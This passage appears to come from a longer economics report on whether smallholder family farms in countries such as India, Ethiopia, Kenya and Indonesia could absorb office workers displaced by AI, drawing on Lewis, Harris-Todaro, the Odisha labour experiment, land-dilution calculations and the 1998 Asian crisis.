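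Zhou Qiren, an economist at Peking University, wants rural households to have clear, tradable land rights. Migrants could then use the money from their plots to settle in the city, and the farmers who stayed could build up farms large enough to live on. The historian Qin Hui rejects the argument that land serves as insurance. He argues that the state owes its citizens social security, and that calling a tiny field "insurance" lets it avoid paying for it.

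Defenders of the system reply that the state has not offered hundreds of millions of rural people pensions and unemployment benefits comparable to those in cities, so a land market would remove the protection that land provides before anything replaces it. They add that larger farms mainly save labour, which China's villages have plenty of, and do not necessarily grow more per hectare. Supporters of a market answer that the ban on sales has not kept land in farmers' hands, because local governments can take it for building at low prices, while owners with full rights could hold out for more. They also think farmers can judge for themselves whether to sell.

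Zhang Wei and Lee cite a 2017 study by Hayward, who found a similar split among officials over large agribusiness. None of Hayward's interviewees believed that Beijing saw agribusiness as the main route to modern farming. Opponents of large farms argue that companies from the city have helped to push villagers off the land. Leasing is a partial compromise, because farms can grow while households keep their claims to the land. It would come under strain if many migrants lost their jobs at once and wanted their fields back before the leases ended. The case for letting households keep their plots is stronger while the state does not pay for another safety net.

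### The workers AI hits first

For the young office workers whom AI affects first, many of them women, the main advantage over the migrants in these studies is money. A bookkeeper with savings can buy seed and food for the first season, and rent a field if she has no family land.

A junior clerk is likely to have a weak claim to land. Some African professionals own farms, but they tend to be older. Jayne and colleagues report that among Zambians who used earnings from other work to buy a medium-sized farm, most did so after age forty, and about 60% were current or former public employees. A junior clerk in Lusaka has not had time to do the same. If clerks own farmland at the same rate as other urban households in Zambia, about three in four have none, though some of those could use a parent's plot. Women may have to ask a brother first. In China, an office worker with urban registration usually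 has no contracted plot.

Skill may be the hardest condition to meet. Someone who went from school to university to an office may have helped with a harvest as a child but never run a farm. A cleaner who loses work because a laid-off clerk can no longer pay her is more likely to have grown up on a farm, to have brothers still working it and to know when to plant, but she would go home with less money than the clerk.

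## How a family farm takes in an extra worker

A family can take back a relative whom no employer would hire. A business hires a worker only if she adds more to its income than her wage. A family that grows its own food can feed a returning daughter who adds less to the harvest than she eats, provided the others accept smaller portions. Her work usually adds a little to the harvest, though in the slack months there may be almost nothing for her to do. Many people who lose city jobs therefore try casual work in the city before they return to the farm.

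### Sharing the harvest

Suppose a family's plot yields Q = 100 × √L baskets of maize a year, where L is the number of people working on it. The plot stays the same size, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. The figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

| Workers | Harvest | Added by the last worker | Share per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 141.4 | 41.4 | 70.7 |
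| 3 | 173.2 | 31.8 | 57.7 |
| 4 | 200.0 | 26.8 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 223.6 | 23.6 | 44.7 |
| 6 | 244.9 | 21.3 | 40.8 |
| 7 | 264.6 | 19.6 | 37.8 |

Four workers produce 200 baskets, or 50 each. When a sister comes home from the city and joins them, the harvest rises to 223.6 baskets, or 44.7 each. She adds 23.6 baskets, which economists call her marginal product, and receives 44.7, the average product. The difference comes from the other four, who each lose 5.3 baskets.

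They lose more if she used to send money home. If her remittances bought the family 20 baskets a year, the four had 55 baskets each while she was away, and each loses 10.3 baskets, almost a fifth, when she returns.

A company that owned the same plot and paid a wage worth 45 baskets would hire one person, because a second would add only 41.4 baskets. It would keep 55 baskets as profit. The family keeps the whole crop, so it can use that grain to feed relatives. Tenant families are less able to do this. If a landlord took half the crop, the five workers would have only 22.4 baskets each.

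Sharing also has a limit. If a person needs 40 baskets to get through the year, the plot can support a sixth worker, but a seventh would leave everyone short. Families don't always share equally, either, and may give an unmarried sister a smaller portion or expect her to spend her savings on fertiliser.

### Surplus labour

In crowded countries, an extra farm worker might add nothing to output. Lewis (1954), in *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour*, argued that many family plots were so small that if some members left for other jobs, the rest could farm the land just as well by working harder. Economists call the people a farm could spare "surplus labour" or the "hidden unemployed".

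Arthur Lewis built a model to explain how poor countries industrialise. In it, modern businesses hire workers until the last one adds only as much value as the wage. That wage depends on how much people could eat on the family farm, because few will leave home for less. A family member who eats 44.7 baskets a year at home will want at least that much from an employer. Lewis observed that businesses usually paid at least 30% more than workers could get on the farm, partly because cities cost more to live in. In the model, businesses reinvest their profits and hire more people from the farms, and wages stay low until the farms run out of surplus workers.

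Job losses would reverse this process. If the returning sister adds nothing to the harvest, the five share the same 200 baskets and get 40 each. If the village has spare land, she could clear a new field and everyone might keep 50. Lewis thought surplus labour existed in places such as Egypt, India and Jamaica, but said that parts of Africa and Latin America were short of male workers.

Lewis rejected Marx's claim that machines could add to the surplus of workers, because investment had so far reduced it. AI could have the effect that Marx described.

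Other economists doubted that surplus labour was common even in Asia. Harris and Todaro (1970), in *Migration, Unemployment and Development*, assumed that an extra farm worker always adds some output. They cited evidence against surplus labour in Southeast Asia and Latin America, and wrote that few if any economists would seriously claim a general labour surplus in tropical Africa.

On either view, the farm hides some of the unemployment that job losses cause. Suppose the sister's city employer paid her the equivalent of 60 baskets a year, and her work was worth at least that much. On the farm she adds 23.6 baskets, so the country's output falls by at least 36.4, even if the unemployment rate does not change.

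### An experiment in 60 Indian villages

Between 2014 and 2018, Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (*Labor Rationing*, 2021) looked for hidden unemployment by taking workers out of villages in Odisha, India, where many men combine day labour with a small farm or shop. In 30 villages they gave temporary factory jobs elsewhere to about a quarter of the men who did casual work. In another 30 they hired only one to five men per village. The jobs lasted two to four weeks and paid at least the local wage. So many men signed up that they could choose among them at random.

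They give an example in which ten men want work at the going wage, but the village has only five jobs. If four men leave, six are left for the same five jobs, so employers can fill every job without raising pay. If all ten had been working, employers would have had to offer more to replace the four.

In the slack months, neither wages nor the total amount of paid work in the village changed. The men who stayed behind took the vacant jobs and worked for pay on about 20% of days, compared with 14.5% in the villages where the researchers had hired almost nobody. At least a quarter of the men in the casual workforce therefore wanted paid work and could do it, but had none.

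In the busier months, wages rose by 5% and paid work in the village fell by 22%. Farmers and other employers were more likely to bring in workers from outside, and there were signs that they cultivated less than they wanted. Breza and colleagues avoided the two busiest months, August, when farmers plant, and December, when they harvest.

The factory workers' spending probably didn't create the extra work for other men in the village, because that work disappeared as soon as the factory jobs ended, when the workers had just received their final wages. A rise in slack-month wages too small for the researchers to detect is also an unlikely explanation. The largest rise consistent with their data was about 2%, and the men would have had to be implausibly sensitive to pay to work so much more in response.

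The experiment also showed that, in the slack months, men from farms with little land per person worked their own land largely because they could not find better work. When paid jobs became available, they cut the days they spent on it by 64%.

The usual measure of unemployment did not show this. It counts only people who did no work that day but wanted some, so it leaves out a man who spent the morning weeding because nobody had hired him. By that measure, the experiment had no clear effect on unemployment in the slack months. Breza and colleagues also asked whether the men would have taken a job at the going wage, and by this second measure the experiment reduced unemployment by seven percentage points.

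### What more workers would do to a village

Nobody moved back to a village in the experiment, so its implications for returning workers have to be inferred. In the slack months, newcomers would probably share the existing jobs with everyone else. If two migrants joined the ten men competing for five jobs, each man would find work about 42% of the time instead of 50%. He would spend more days on a family plot that already has enough workers.

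An extra worker would be more useful at planting and harvest. The family might feed her for twelve months in return for a few weeks of work it needed. If she could have come home only for those weeks, the average of 23.6 baskets would make this arrangement look better than it is.

More workers would not necessarily push wages down, because village wages rise more easily than they fall. Kaur (2019), in *Nominal Wage Rigidity in Village Labor Markets*, studied how pay responded to rainfall in 600 Indian districts. Wages rose in good years but did not fall in droughts or after a good year had passed, which left employment 9% lower. Farm workers and employers Kaur surveyed in two Indian states considered wage cuts unfair and expected people to work less hard after one.

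If the same holds when migrants come home, everyone will get fewer days of work at the old wage. Wages may fall if many migrants return at once, however. Thakur (2020), in *Economic Implications of Reverse Migration in India*, reports that rural wages fell sharply in the regions that received migrants during the Covid-19 lockdown, though the lockdown had also reduced the demand for labour.

The Odisha experiment was also limited to men, because women there were unwilling or unable to travel outside the village for work, and it was too short to measure harvests. It showed that many small farmers would rather have had a paid job, but not that their work on the farm was useless. A returning worker could dig a well or weed more thoroughly, and the family would see the benefit months later.

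### A chance of a job in the city

Harris and Todaro wanted to explain why people in tropical Africa kept moving to cities where many were already out of work. They argued that people compare farm earnings with the *expected* city wage, which is the wage multiplied by the chance of having a job. If the city wage is 60 baskets and three out of four workers have jobs, the expected wage is 45 baskets. Migration stops when farm earnings equal the expected wage.

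The same arithmetic also applies to job losses. Suppose a city has 100 workers and 75 jobs that pay 60 baskets, and people can earn 45 baskets on the farm. If AI removes 15 jobs, people leave until the remaining 60 jobs again cover three-quarters of the workers, which happens when 80 workers are left. Twenty people go home, more than the 15 jobs lost, because the losses also reduce the chances of people who were already looking for work.

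In practice, fewer workers would leave the city, because each person who returns lowers what the others can earn on the farm, and some city workers have no village to go to. Harris and Todaro applied the same logic to migration into cities, warning that creating city jobs could increase urban unemployment by attracting more people than there were new jobs.

A worker's choice between the farm and the city depends heavily on whether she counts her share of the harvest or what she adds to it. The sister would receive 44.7 baskets at home, so she would be better off there if her chance of a city job were below about 75%. But she would add only 23.6 baskets to the family's harvest, so the family as a whole would have more with her in the city if her chance were above 39%, since 39% of 60 is about 23.6. Between 39% and 75%, she would eat better at home, but the family would have more if she kept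 looking for a city job.

Harris and Todaro's model used the smaller figure, the amount a worker adds. They argued that African migrants often kept receiving income from family land while away, and commonly hired people to work it. They noted that the model could easily use the average share instead. If a migrant has hired a labourer to work her land, the labourer may also lose his job when she returns.

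These sums help explain why a family might send money to a jobless migrant instead of asking her to come home, as households in Sab Jaroen did. If the four on the farm support her in the city, the five of them share 200 baskets a year, or 40 each. If she comes home, they have 44.7 each. Supporting her in the city leaves each member with 4.7 fewer baskets, but she might find a job there that pays 60. Harris and Todaro observed that rural relatives in Africa commonly supported migrants who were temporarily out of work.

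Their model fits office workers less well in one respect, because it assumes that every worker in the city has the same chance of getting a job. AI would reduce a bookkeeper's chances far more than a plumber's, and her family might not want to pay for a search that could last for years.

### Informal work as the rival fallback

A displaced worker has options besides an office job and the farm. She can sell snacks, deliver parcels or repair phones while she keeps applying for jobs.

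Even a poor income from such work can keep her in the city. Suppose she can earn the equivalent of 25 baskets a year from a stall when she has no proper job. Counting only her own income, she is now better off going home only if her chance of a proper job is below about 56%, rather than 75%. The family as a whole does better with her in the city whatever her chances, because even the stall brings in slightly more than the 23.6 baskets she would add to the harvest. Rent and higher food prices in the city could easily make the family better off with her at home.

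A new street stall does not bring new customers. If ten stalls sell 500 lunches a day between them and an eleventh opens, each may end up selling about 45. The newcomer has an income, but most of it used to go to the other ten. Relatives on a farm bear a similar loss but can at least discuss it, while the other stallholders have no say.

Lewis recognised this problem. His examples of hidden unemployment included dock workers, jobbing gardeners, petty traders and the young men who rush forward to carry a visitor's bag. He thought many of these trades could lose half their workers without reducing output. *What development economists miss in the Lewis Model*, a working paper from SOAS in London, criticises later economists for often treating his low-productivity sector as if it were simply agriculture.

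Recent evidence from Kenya supports Lewis on this point. In *Slack and Economic Development*, Walker, Shah and colleagues (2024) measured how fully firms in towns and villages used their workers and equipment. Small firms and firms with poor access to markets used them least. Many could produce substantially more without hiring anyone, by cutting idle time, according to a summary on the development research website VoxDev, so another such seller adds little to output. Idle capacity was lower in urban areas than in rural ones, so a newcomer may add more in a city than in a village shop.

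### A model of cheaper AI and informal work

Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, studied how cheaper AI affects informal work in a model based on a typical Latin American economy, where half of all workers are informal. Formal firms use machinery, workers and imported AI. Informal businesses use only labour, and each extra worker adds less output than the one before, as on the family plot. People can move freely between the two sectors, which pay the same wage, and a single household represents the whole population.

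The outcome depends on how easily formal firms can replace workers with AI, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*. The elasticity is 1.5 if firms use 1.5% more AI per worker when AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. In a simple model, cheaper AI reduces the demand for workers when the elasticity is above 1. Montes-Rojas and colleagues found that formal employment shrinks only above about 1.35. Cheaper AI also lowers firms' costs, so they invest and expand, which offsets some of the job losses.

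In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.5, a 1% fall in the price of AI slightly reduced formal employment and raised informal employment. With an elasticity of 0.8, AI made formal workers more valuable, and employment grew in both sectors.

In the 1.5 case, informal employment rose over five years by about five times as much as formal employment fell. The two sectors start out equal in size, so displaced formal workers can account for only a small part of the increase. Most of it comes from the household choosing to work longer hours because wages have gone up, which is a much better outcome than laid-off workers turning to informal jobs.

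Nobody has directly measured the elasticity for AI in Latin America. Montes-Rojas and colleagues consider values between 0.8 and 1.6 plausible, a range that includes the threshold of 1.35. The threshold also depends on people's buying habits, rising to about 1.88 if customers switch easily between formal and informal goods. The model therefore shows how strongly AI would have to replace workers to push them into informal work, but not whether it will.

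The model's assumptions also remove most of what makes losing a job painful. A bookkeeper who becomes a street vendor earns the same wage and does not spend a month looking for work. Since one household receives all the income, nobody can become poorer while others gain. Montes-Rojas and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot show how AI affects formal and informal workers separately.

The model has no farms. Adding them would give displaced workers somewhere else to go, but changing how people in the model share work might matter more. Its informal businesses hire like companies, taking on workers only while each one brings in at least her wage. A real vendor works for herself, much like a member of a farming family, and can keep trading as long as her takings cover her needs, even if she adds almost nothing to total sales. If the model allowed for this, it would probably show more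 displaced workers crowding into informal work and earning less from it.

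## How many displaced workers the land could support

Farms could absorb displaced workers fairly easily in countries where a large share of people still farm, but not where few do. If 5% of non-farm workers returned to farming, the average farm worker would produce about 3% less in a country where 46% of workers farm, and about 20% less where 8% do. These estimates are rough, and they assume that every returning worker finds a plot. Output would also be falling from today's level, which already leaves many farming families poor.

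### Estimating dilution

Dilution is the fall in output per farm worker when more people work the same land. Its size depends on how many people return and how many were already farming.

Take a country with 1,000 workers and call the farm share s. If a fraction d of the non-farm workers goes back, farms gain d × (1 − s) × 1,000 workers on top of the s × 1,000 they had. The farm workforce therefore grows by the proportion

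r = d(1 − s) / s

The same rate of return to farming increases the number of farmers by a larger percentage where fewer people already farm. In a group of 1,000 people with a farm share of 46%, 460 people farm. If 5% of the other 540 return to farming, the number of farmers rises by 27, or 5.9%. With a farm share of 8%, only 80 people farm, and if 5% of the other 920 return, the number of farmers rises by 46, or 57.5%.

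The next step is to see what the extra workers do to output. On the invented family plot in the previous section, the harvest grew with the square root of the number of workers. If the same holds for a whole country, total output rises by a factor of √(1 + r) while the number of workers rises by a factor of 1 + r. Output per worker then changes by the factor

(1 + r)^(−0.5)

When r is 57.5%, this is 1/√1.575, or about 0.80, which is a fall of 20%.

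| Share of non-farm workers who return (d) | Farm share (s) | Rise in farm workforce (r) | Fall in output per farm worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 5.9% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 8% | 57.5% | 20% |
| 30% | 46% | 35% | 14% |
| 30% | 8% | 345% | 53% |

Even a 5% return to farming is a pessimistic assumption for today's office AI. In a country where 8% of workers farm, the 4.5% of jobs that the World Bank considers at risk would be about 4.9% of non-farm jobs. About 5% of non-farm workers would therefore return only if nearly every job at risk disappeared and everyone who lost one went home to farm. A 30% return would probably require machines that also do manual work, or a slump that spread well beyond office work.

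### Eight countries compared

The last column of the next table uses the formula in reverse to give the share of non-farm workers who could return to farming before output per farm worker fell by 10%, a threshold chosen only for comparison.

| Country | Farm share | Fall in output per farm worker if 5% return | Fall if 30% return | Share who could return before a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 62.4% | 1.5% | 8% | 39% |
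| India | 41.6% | 3.3% | 16% | 17% |
| Nigeria | 33.5% | 4.6% | 21% | 12% |
| Indonesia | 27.3% | 6.1% | 25% | 8.8% |
| China | 21.7% | 8.0% | 31% | 6.5% |
| Philippines | 20.5% | 8.5% | 32% | 6.0% |
| Brazil | 7.6% | 21% | 54% | 1.9% |
| South Africa | 5.4% | 27% | 60% | 1.3% |

The farm share for Ethiopia comes from an African Development Bank review reported by Business Front. The shares for India, China, Brazil and South Africa come from HistorySaid's *BRICS+* table for 2025, those for Indonesia and the Philippines from its *ASEAN* table, and Nigeria's from the same site. HistorySaid appears to repost the ILO's modelled estimates, so the small gap between China and the Philippines means little. The gap between Ethiopia and Brazil is far too large to be measurement error.

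Farms have the most room for displaced city workers in countries where AI would displace the fewest. Ethiopia's farms could absorb more than a third of the country's non-farm workers before output per farm worker fell by 10%, but Ethiopia has few call centres or large accounting departments where AI could replace workers. The Philippines has a large outsourcing industry, and its farms have much less room for extra workers.

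The formula probably overestimates how many workers the land could support in Brazil and South Africa. It spreads returning workers across all farmland, including large commercial farms, which hire workers only when they need them. Returning workers would have to crowd onto the smaller area that families farm.

### The families that take people in

In India, some families would lose much more than the national average of 3.3%, because the loss would fall only on those that a displaced worker returns to. A household with the average farm income of 5,300 rupees a month and two people working the land earns 2,650 rupees per worker. If a brother comes home from the city and the square-root rule holds, farm income rises to about 6,490 rupees, or 2,160 per worker. The original two would each have 18% less.

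Losses can be low on average across a country but heavy in the villages that sent the most people to the city. If one region supplies a country's clerks and call-centre agents, most of those who return would go there.

### Whether extra hands raise yields

*Land dynamics and future trajectories of structural transformation in Africa* (Jayne, 2014) splits output per farm worker into output per hectare and hectares per worker. When 46 people join 80 on the same land, hectares per worker fall by 37%. The smaller 20% fall in output per worker calculated with the square root is therefore possible only if output per hectare rises by about 25%.

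Rainfed crops in sub-Saharan Africa yield only 24% of what they could under good management, according to FAO's *The State of the World's Land and Water Resources* (2025). Part of the gap comes from a shortage of labour at planting and weeding time, which a returning worker could help fill. But FAO identifies a lack of nutrients as the most important soil problem holding yields back. An extra worker can spread manure, but that can't make up for fertiliser the family can't afford.

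Many Asian rice farms have less room to raise their yields. In about half of rice-growing countries, farmers already get at least 80% of the attainable yield.

If extra workers added nothing to the harvest, as Lewis thought was the case in crowded countries, the same output would be divided among more workers. If 5% of non-farm workers returned to farming, output per farm worker would fall by 5.5% where farming's share of employment is 46% and by 37% where it is 8%, instead of 2.8% and 20%. If 30% returned, it would fall by 26% and 78%. If newcomers could instead clear new fields as good as the old ones, output per worker would not fall at all, so much depends on how much spare land there is.

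### Land per farm worker

The world had 1,580 million hectares of cropland in 2021, according to FAO's *Land statistics and indicators 2000–2021*. That is about 1.7 hectares for each of the 916 million people who worked in agriculture in 2023. Few smallholders have that much, because large farms hold most of the land.

India's average holding shrank from 2.28 hectares in 1970–71 to 1.08 in 2015–16, and to 0.74 in 2021–22, according to *Only farming gets the “subsistence” label*. Farms in much of Africa have shrunk too. Jayne brings together national surveys of small farms:

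| Country and survey year | Average farm (hectares) | Land per person (hectares) | Land per person in the quarter of households with least (hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia, 2001 | 2.76 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Kenya, 2010 | 1.86 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Ethiopia, 1996 | 1.17 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Malawi, 1998 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Rwanda, 2000 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

In Rwanda, the quarter of households with the least land had 200 square metres per person, less than the area of a tennis court. The surveys are old, and plots will have shrunk further where the population has kept growing faster than farmland.

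African farms will have to take in many more people even if nobody returns from the city. In 2013 the United Nations projected that Africa's rural population would grow by about 48% by 2050. If the farm workforce grew as much on the same land, output per worker would fall by 18% under the square-root formula, before counting anyone displaced by AI.

### Room for new cropland

Sub-Saharan Africa has roughly half of the world's unused land that could grow crops, according to one estimate Jayne cites. He lists about 182 million hectares there, excluding forests, but the Democratic Republic of Congo has 46.5% of that land, and eight countries together have 88%. Kenya has about 800,000 hectares and Ethiopia 650,000. Ethiopia, which has more than 100 million people, could fit about 560,000 farms of the average size in the 1996 survey on its unused land.

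These estimates depend heavily on which land counts as available. Chamberlin, Jayne and Headey (2014), in *Scarcity amidst abundance?*, considered where farming would be profitable as well as where crops would grow. They found that many of the countries with spare land are fragile states, that between half and two-thirds of this spare land is under forest, and that most of it is far from any market for seed or crops. They concluded that small farmers in most African countries could profitably farm much less new land in the near future than people usually assume. HuffPost's *Land dynamics in Africa* reports their estimate that 47% of 202 million hectares of potential cropland was less than six hours from a market, which can still be a long trip for perishable crops.

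According to FAO's newer figures, some 4 billion hectares worldwide have soil and climate good enough for crops, two and a half times the present cropland, but forests and pastures cover much of this land. After ruling out forests and protected areas, FAO finds about 160 million hectares of good grassland that farmers might cultivate, though herders already use much of the world's grassland. Around half of the 160 million is in Africa, 40 million hectares are in the Americas, 30 million are in Europe, and only about 10 million are in Asia and Oceania together.

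Africa added 75 million hectares of cropland between 2001 and 2023, according to FAO figures in The Eastleigh Voice's *Africa fueling global cropland growth as food demand intensifies*. That is about 3.4 million hectares a year. But Jayne cites a forecast that 122 million young Africans would enter the labour force between 2010 and 2020, slightly more than half of them from rural areas, which is over six million rural entrants a year. Not all of them would farm, but at one hectare each, the new cropland would have been enough for only about half of them. Displaced city workers would compete with these young people for land.

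Spare land is also in the wrong place for a fallback. In sub-Saharan Africa, 82% of rural people live on a fifth of the rural land, according to Jayne, so a returning worker's relatives probably live in a crowded district. She could move to a sparsely populated one, but she would have no family there to house or feed her until the first harvest.

### Soil, water and heat

About 1.7 billion people live in areas where damage to the land by human activity has cut crop yields by 10%, according to FAO's *1.7 billion people experience lower crop yields due to land degradation* (2025). Asian countries have the most people affected. Today's harvests already reflect this loss, so it does not add to the falls in the tables above, but returning workers would often join farms on worn-out soil. More people on the same plot could make the soil worse if the family stopped resting its fields, or better if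 the extra workers built terraces and composted waste. FAO estimates that reversing a tenth of the damage on existing cropland could feed another 154 million people a year.

Many small farmers live where poor land is common, and families there have no better land to use. When farmers use no fertiliser or pesticides and little machinery, more than two-fifths of the cropland in Africa and in Asia is only marginally suitable.

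Irrigation would help the land support more people, since irrigated land yields 76% more on average than rainfed land. Farmers in most of Asia already irrigate on a large scale, and rivers and groundwater in many dry areas are under strain. Sub-Saharan Africa has more unused water, but using it requires pumps and canals, which a family that has just lost a city wage is unlikely to be able to afford.

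Climate change will shift where crops grow well. FAO compared the land suited to four rainfed crops in 2001–2020 with projections for 2081–2100. In its worst case, with very high emissions, the area well suited to wheat shrinks by 57% in Africa and 22% in Asia. Southern Africa loses land suited to maize, and Zambia, one of the countries with the most spare land, loses land suited to cassava. Countries in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, gain land suited to maize. With low emissions, the world's total suitable area rises for all four crops, though Africa and Asia still lose some land suited to wheat.

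These projections are for the end of the century and leave out droughts and floods. For someone who loses a job in the next ten years, bad seasons matter more than gradual shifts in where crops can grow. Extreme weather already destroys about $123 billion of farm output a year, around 5% of what agriculture adds to the world economy.

### Enough to eat

A person eating 2,200 calories a day, all from maize, would need about 220 kg of it a year. *The Future of Work in Agriculture* (Christiaensen, Rutledge and Taylor, 2020) puts average cereal yields at about 1.5 tonnes per hectare in Africa, 3 in India and 6 in China. At the African yield, each person would need about 0.15 hectares, with nothing left over for seed, sales or losses to rats.

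The average Ethiopian farm in Jayne's table had 1.17 hectares and about five people. In a normal year, it could have grown enough grain for about eight, leaving food for three more. If drought halved the harvest, it would have fed only four, fewer than already lived there. The quarter of households with the least land had 0.03 hectares per person, a fifth of what they needed, so they must already have been buying most of their food or going short.

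Jayne describes a similar pattern among African smallholders more widely. At least half of farm households have less than one hectare and tend to buy more food than they sell, while about 5% of smallholder farms produce half of the surplus grain. A returning worker is therefore more likely to join a family that buys more food than it sells than one with surplus grain.

Indian farms are smaller but yield more per hectare. At 3 tonnes per hectare, the average holding of 0.74 hectares would grow grain for about ten people. That figure is too high for farms without irrigation, and it doesn't apply to families that grow cotton or have less land than average. Still, for most Indian families with an average plot, a returning relative would strain the household budget before the grain supply.

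The survival test is easiest to pass where newcomers are few relative to existing farmers. In the example where farming employs 46% of workers, if 5% of non-farm workers returned to the land, there would be one newcomer for every 17 farm workers. Families with above-average plots could probably feed them in an ordinary year. If farming employed only 8% of workers, the same rate of return would bring more than one newcomer for every two farm workers, and many would have to join families without enough land.

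### A job, with few hours

Almost any number of returning workers could pass the employment test, because six people can weed a field that needs only three. But they would not have enough work to fill the year.

In Ethiopia, 62.4% of workers are in agriculture but produce only 34.8% of national output, according to Bank of Scotland's *Ethiopia* guide, which uses World Bank data. The average non-farm worker produces about three times as much as the average farm worker. Christiaensen and colleagues argue that much of this kind of gap, which economists have often taken as proof that farming is unproductive, comes from how productivity is measured. Studies that use household surveys, adjust for skill and count output per hour find that farm labour is about as productive as other labour. Farm workers produce less over a year because they have far fewer hours of useful work, with most of the shortfall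 between planting and harvest.

A returning worker's labor at harvest could therefore be worth as much per hour as work in a shop, but in the slack months she would add to the shortage of work. Irrigating a second crop or keeping dairy cows would fill part of the gap, though both cost money.

Some displaced workers might do better in businesses that mill, transport or sell food. In eastern and southern Africa, only 7% of people work mainly in these off-farm food businesses, but the businesses account for 25% of hours worked. A former bookkeeper could be more useful to a grain trader than on a family farm. However, these jobs depend on customers with money to spend, and widespread job losses would leave fewer such customers.

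### A decent living

The land comes closest to failing the last test. *What Farm Size Sustains a Living?* (2022), a study led by Wytze Marinus of Wageningen University in the Netherlands, calculated how much land a family needs to earn a "living income", which covers a nutritious diet, housing, schooling, health care and some unexpected costs. The study used surveys of 388 households at three sites in the East African highlands. The researchers estimated the value of crops per hectare, subtracted the cost of seed and fertiliser, and divided the living income by the result.

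| Site | Median farm (hectares) | Farm needed for a living income (hectares) | Households with that much land | Households with enough land if yields rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyando, Kenya | 0.8 | 3.6 | 0% | 27% |
| Rakai, Uganda | 1.8 | 2.4 | 27% | 92% |
| Lushoto, Tanzania | 0.8 | 2.1 | 4% | 70% |

The last column assumes that yields rise to more than three times their current level, which is half of what local rain would allow if nothing else limited the crops. The farm sizes are minimums, because the study left out the cost of labour and the risk of bad prices or weather. On the other hand, families in such surveys often under-report their income.

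Many families have income from livestock and off-farm work as well as crops. With all of these included, 29% of households in Nyando, 27% in Rakai and 17% in Lushoto had a living income. In Nyando and Rakai, better-off households earned a larger share of their income off the farm than poor ones did, and the very poorest relied mostly on their crops. If a daughter loses her city job, her family may therefore lose off-farm income and depend more on its crops, as the poorest households do.

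If needs grow in proportion to the number of adults and yields stay the same, one more adult would also raise the land the family needs from 3.6 to 4.5 hectares in Nyando, from 2.4 to 2.9 in Rakai and from 2.1 to 2.7 in Lushoto.

Evidence from real farms is less encouraging about higher yields than the last column of the table. *Narrowing yield gaps does not guarantee a living income from smallholder farming*, by Marinus, Descheemaeker and colleagues, describes a trial in western Kenya in which farmers received vouchers worth $100 a season for seed and fertiliser. Maize yields rose from 16% of the theoretical maximum to between 40% and 50%, according to *Kenyan farms often too small* (2022), an article in Wageningen University's magazine, Resource. Only a third to a half of the farmers with vouchers had incomes above the poverty line, and almost none earned a living income. The trial is most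 relevant to Nyando, which is also in western Kenya and is the site where better yields helped least. Farms in Rakai, with more land and with coffee and bananas to sell, might do better.

Indian families face the same shortage of land. Average farm income was 5,300 rupees a month in a survey from around 2019, and is probably higher in today's rupees. For a family of five, 5,300 rupees a month is 35 rupees (about 36 US cents) a day each. A sixth person who added nothing to the family's income would reduce that to 29 rupees.

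At the East African sites, the median farm would have to be 4.4 times as big in Nyando, 1.3 times in Rakai and 2.6 times in Lushoto to give every household a large enough farm at current yields. There is not enough land for that unless farming expands massively, so *What Farm Size Sustains a Living?* concludes that some families would have to leave farming and find other work. Jayne expects that most rural African households will eventually have to leave farming. He thinks that even with very supportive policies, perhaps 20% to 35% of smallholders could earn cash incomes well above the poverty line from farming.

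## Returns to the farm during short slumps

Farming families in Asia took back large numbers of people who lost city work in the financial crisis of 1997–98 and again in the global slump of 2008–09. They managed to support the returning workers both times, though families that took people in fell behind others for a while and paid work in the villages soon ran short. The support also didn't have to last long, because the cities were hiring again within a year or two.

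### Farm jobs in the crash of 1998

The Asian financial crisis began in July 1997, when Thailand ran short of the dollars it needed to keep the baht at a fixed exchange rate. Investors then pulled money out of neighbouring countries too. Building firms and banks suffered first, then factories.

Indonesia fared worst. Its output fell by 13.7% in 1998, the economists Fallon and Lucas report in their 2002 review of the 1990s crises. Employment fell by 9.8% in manufacturing and 15.8% in construction but rose by 13.3% in farming. Farm employment also rose that year by 3.5% in Thailand and 4% in South Korea.

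Farm jobs in Korea rose by 4%, but only about one worker in ten farmed there, so the increase gave work to roughly 0.4% of the workforce. Total employment still fell by 5.3%.

Under the square-root formula in the previous section, a 13.3% rise in Indonesia's farm workforce, on the same land, would cut output per farm worker by about 6%. But the crisis coincided with drought and fires, which helped to cut rice production by around 10%, according to *Agriculture in times of crisis* (Hooke, Warr and colleagues, 1999), a report for Australia's aid agency. If other crops did as badly as rice, output per farm worker fell by about a fifth.

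### Who the extra farm workers were

Many of Indonesia's new farm workers cannot have been laid-off factory or construction workers. Farming employed more than twice as many Indonesians as manufacturing and construction combined, so a 13.3% rise in farm employment added at least 27 farm workers for every 100 people in those two industries. The two industries lost at most 16 of every 100, so at least 11 of the 27 came from somewhere else.

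Some of the new farm workers had been traders or drivers, and others had not been working at all. In *Economic Shocks, Wealth, and Welfare*, Frankenberg, Smith and Thomas (2003) used a survey that followed the same Indonesian families over time and found that people worked more even as the buying power of wages collapsed. Households also moved in together to share costs. A woman who starts weeding her parents' rice because her husband's wage no longer buys enough food adds one person to the farm workforce, even though nobody has come back from the city.

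The evidence on who moved is mixed. Sandi and Winters (2013), in *Migration in the time of crisis*, cite a study by Thomas and Frankenberg which found that much of the movement during the crisis was the poorest city dwellers rejoining relatives in the countryside. They also cite Safir and Beegle, who found that migration rose, but no more among the workers expected to suffer most than among others. Both could be right if poor families left the city because food had become too expensive, whether or not anyone had lost a job.

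People also move back to villages in good times. In 1995, when Thailand was booming, 31.6% of its working-age internal migrants had moved from town to countryside and 19.3% had moved the other way, according to Paitoonpong's *The Labor Markets*, an overview from the Thailand Development Research Institute. A count of people arriving in villages during a slump therefore includes many who would have come anyway.

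### Thailand's farms by season

Thai farm employment rises and falls by several million people within a year, so an annual figure such as Fallon and Lucas's 3.5% depends heavily on which months it covers. Paitoonpong reports total employment and the share of workers in farm occupations for each February, in the dry season, and each August, when farmers plant rice. Multiplying the two gives the number of farm workers.

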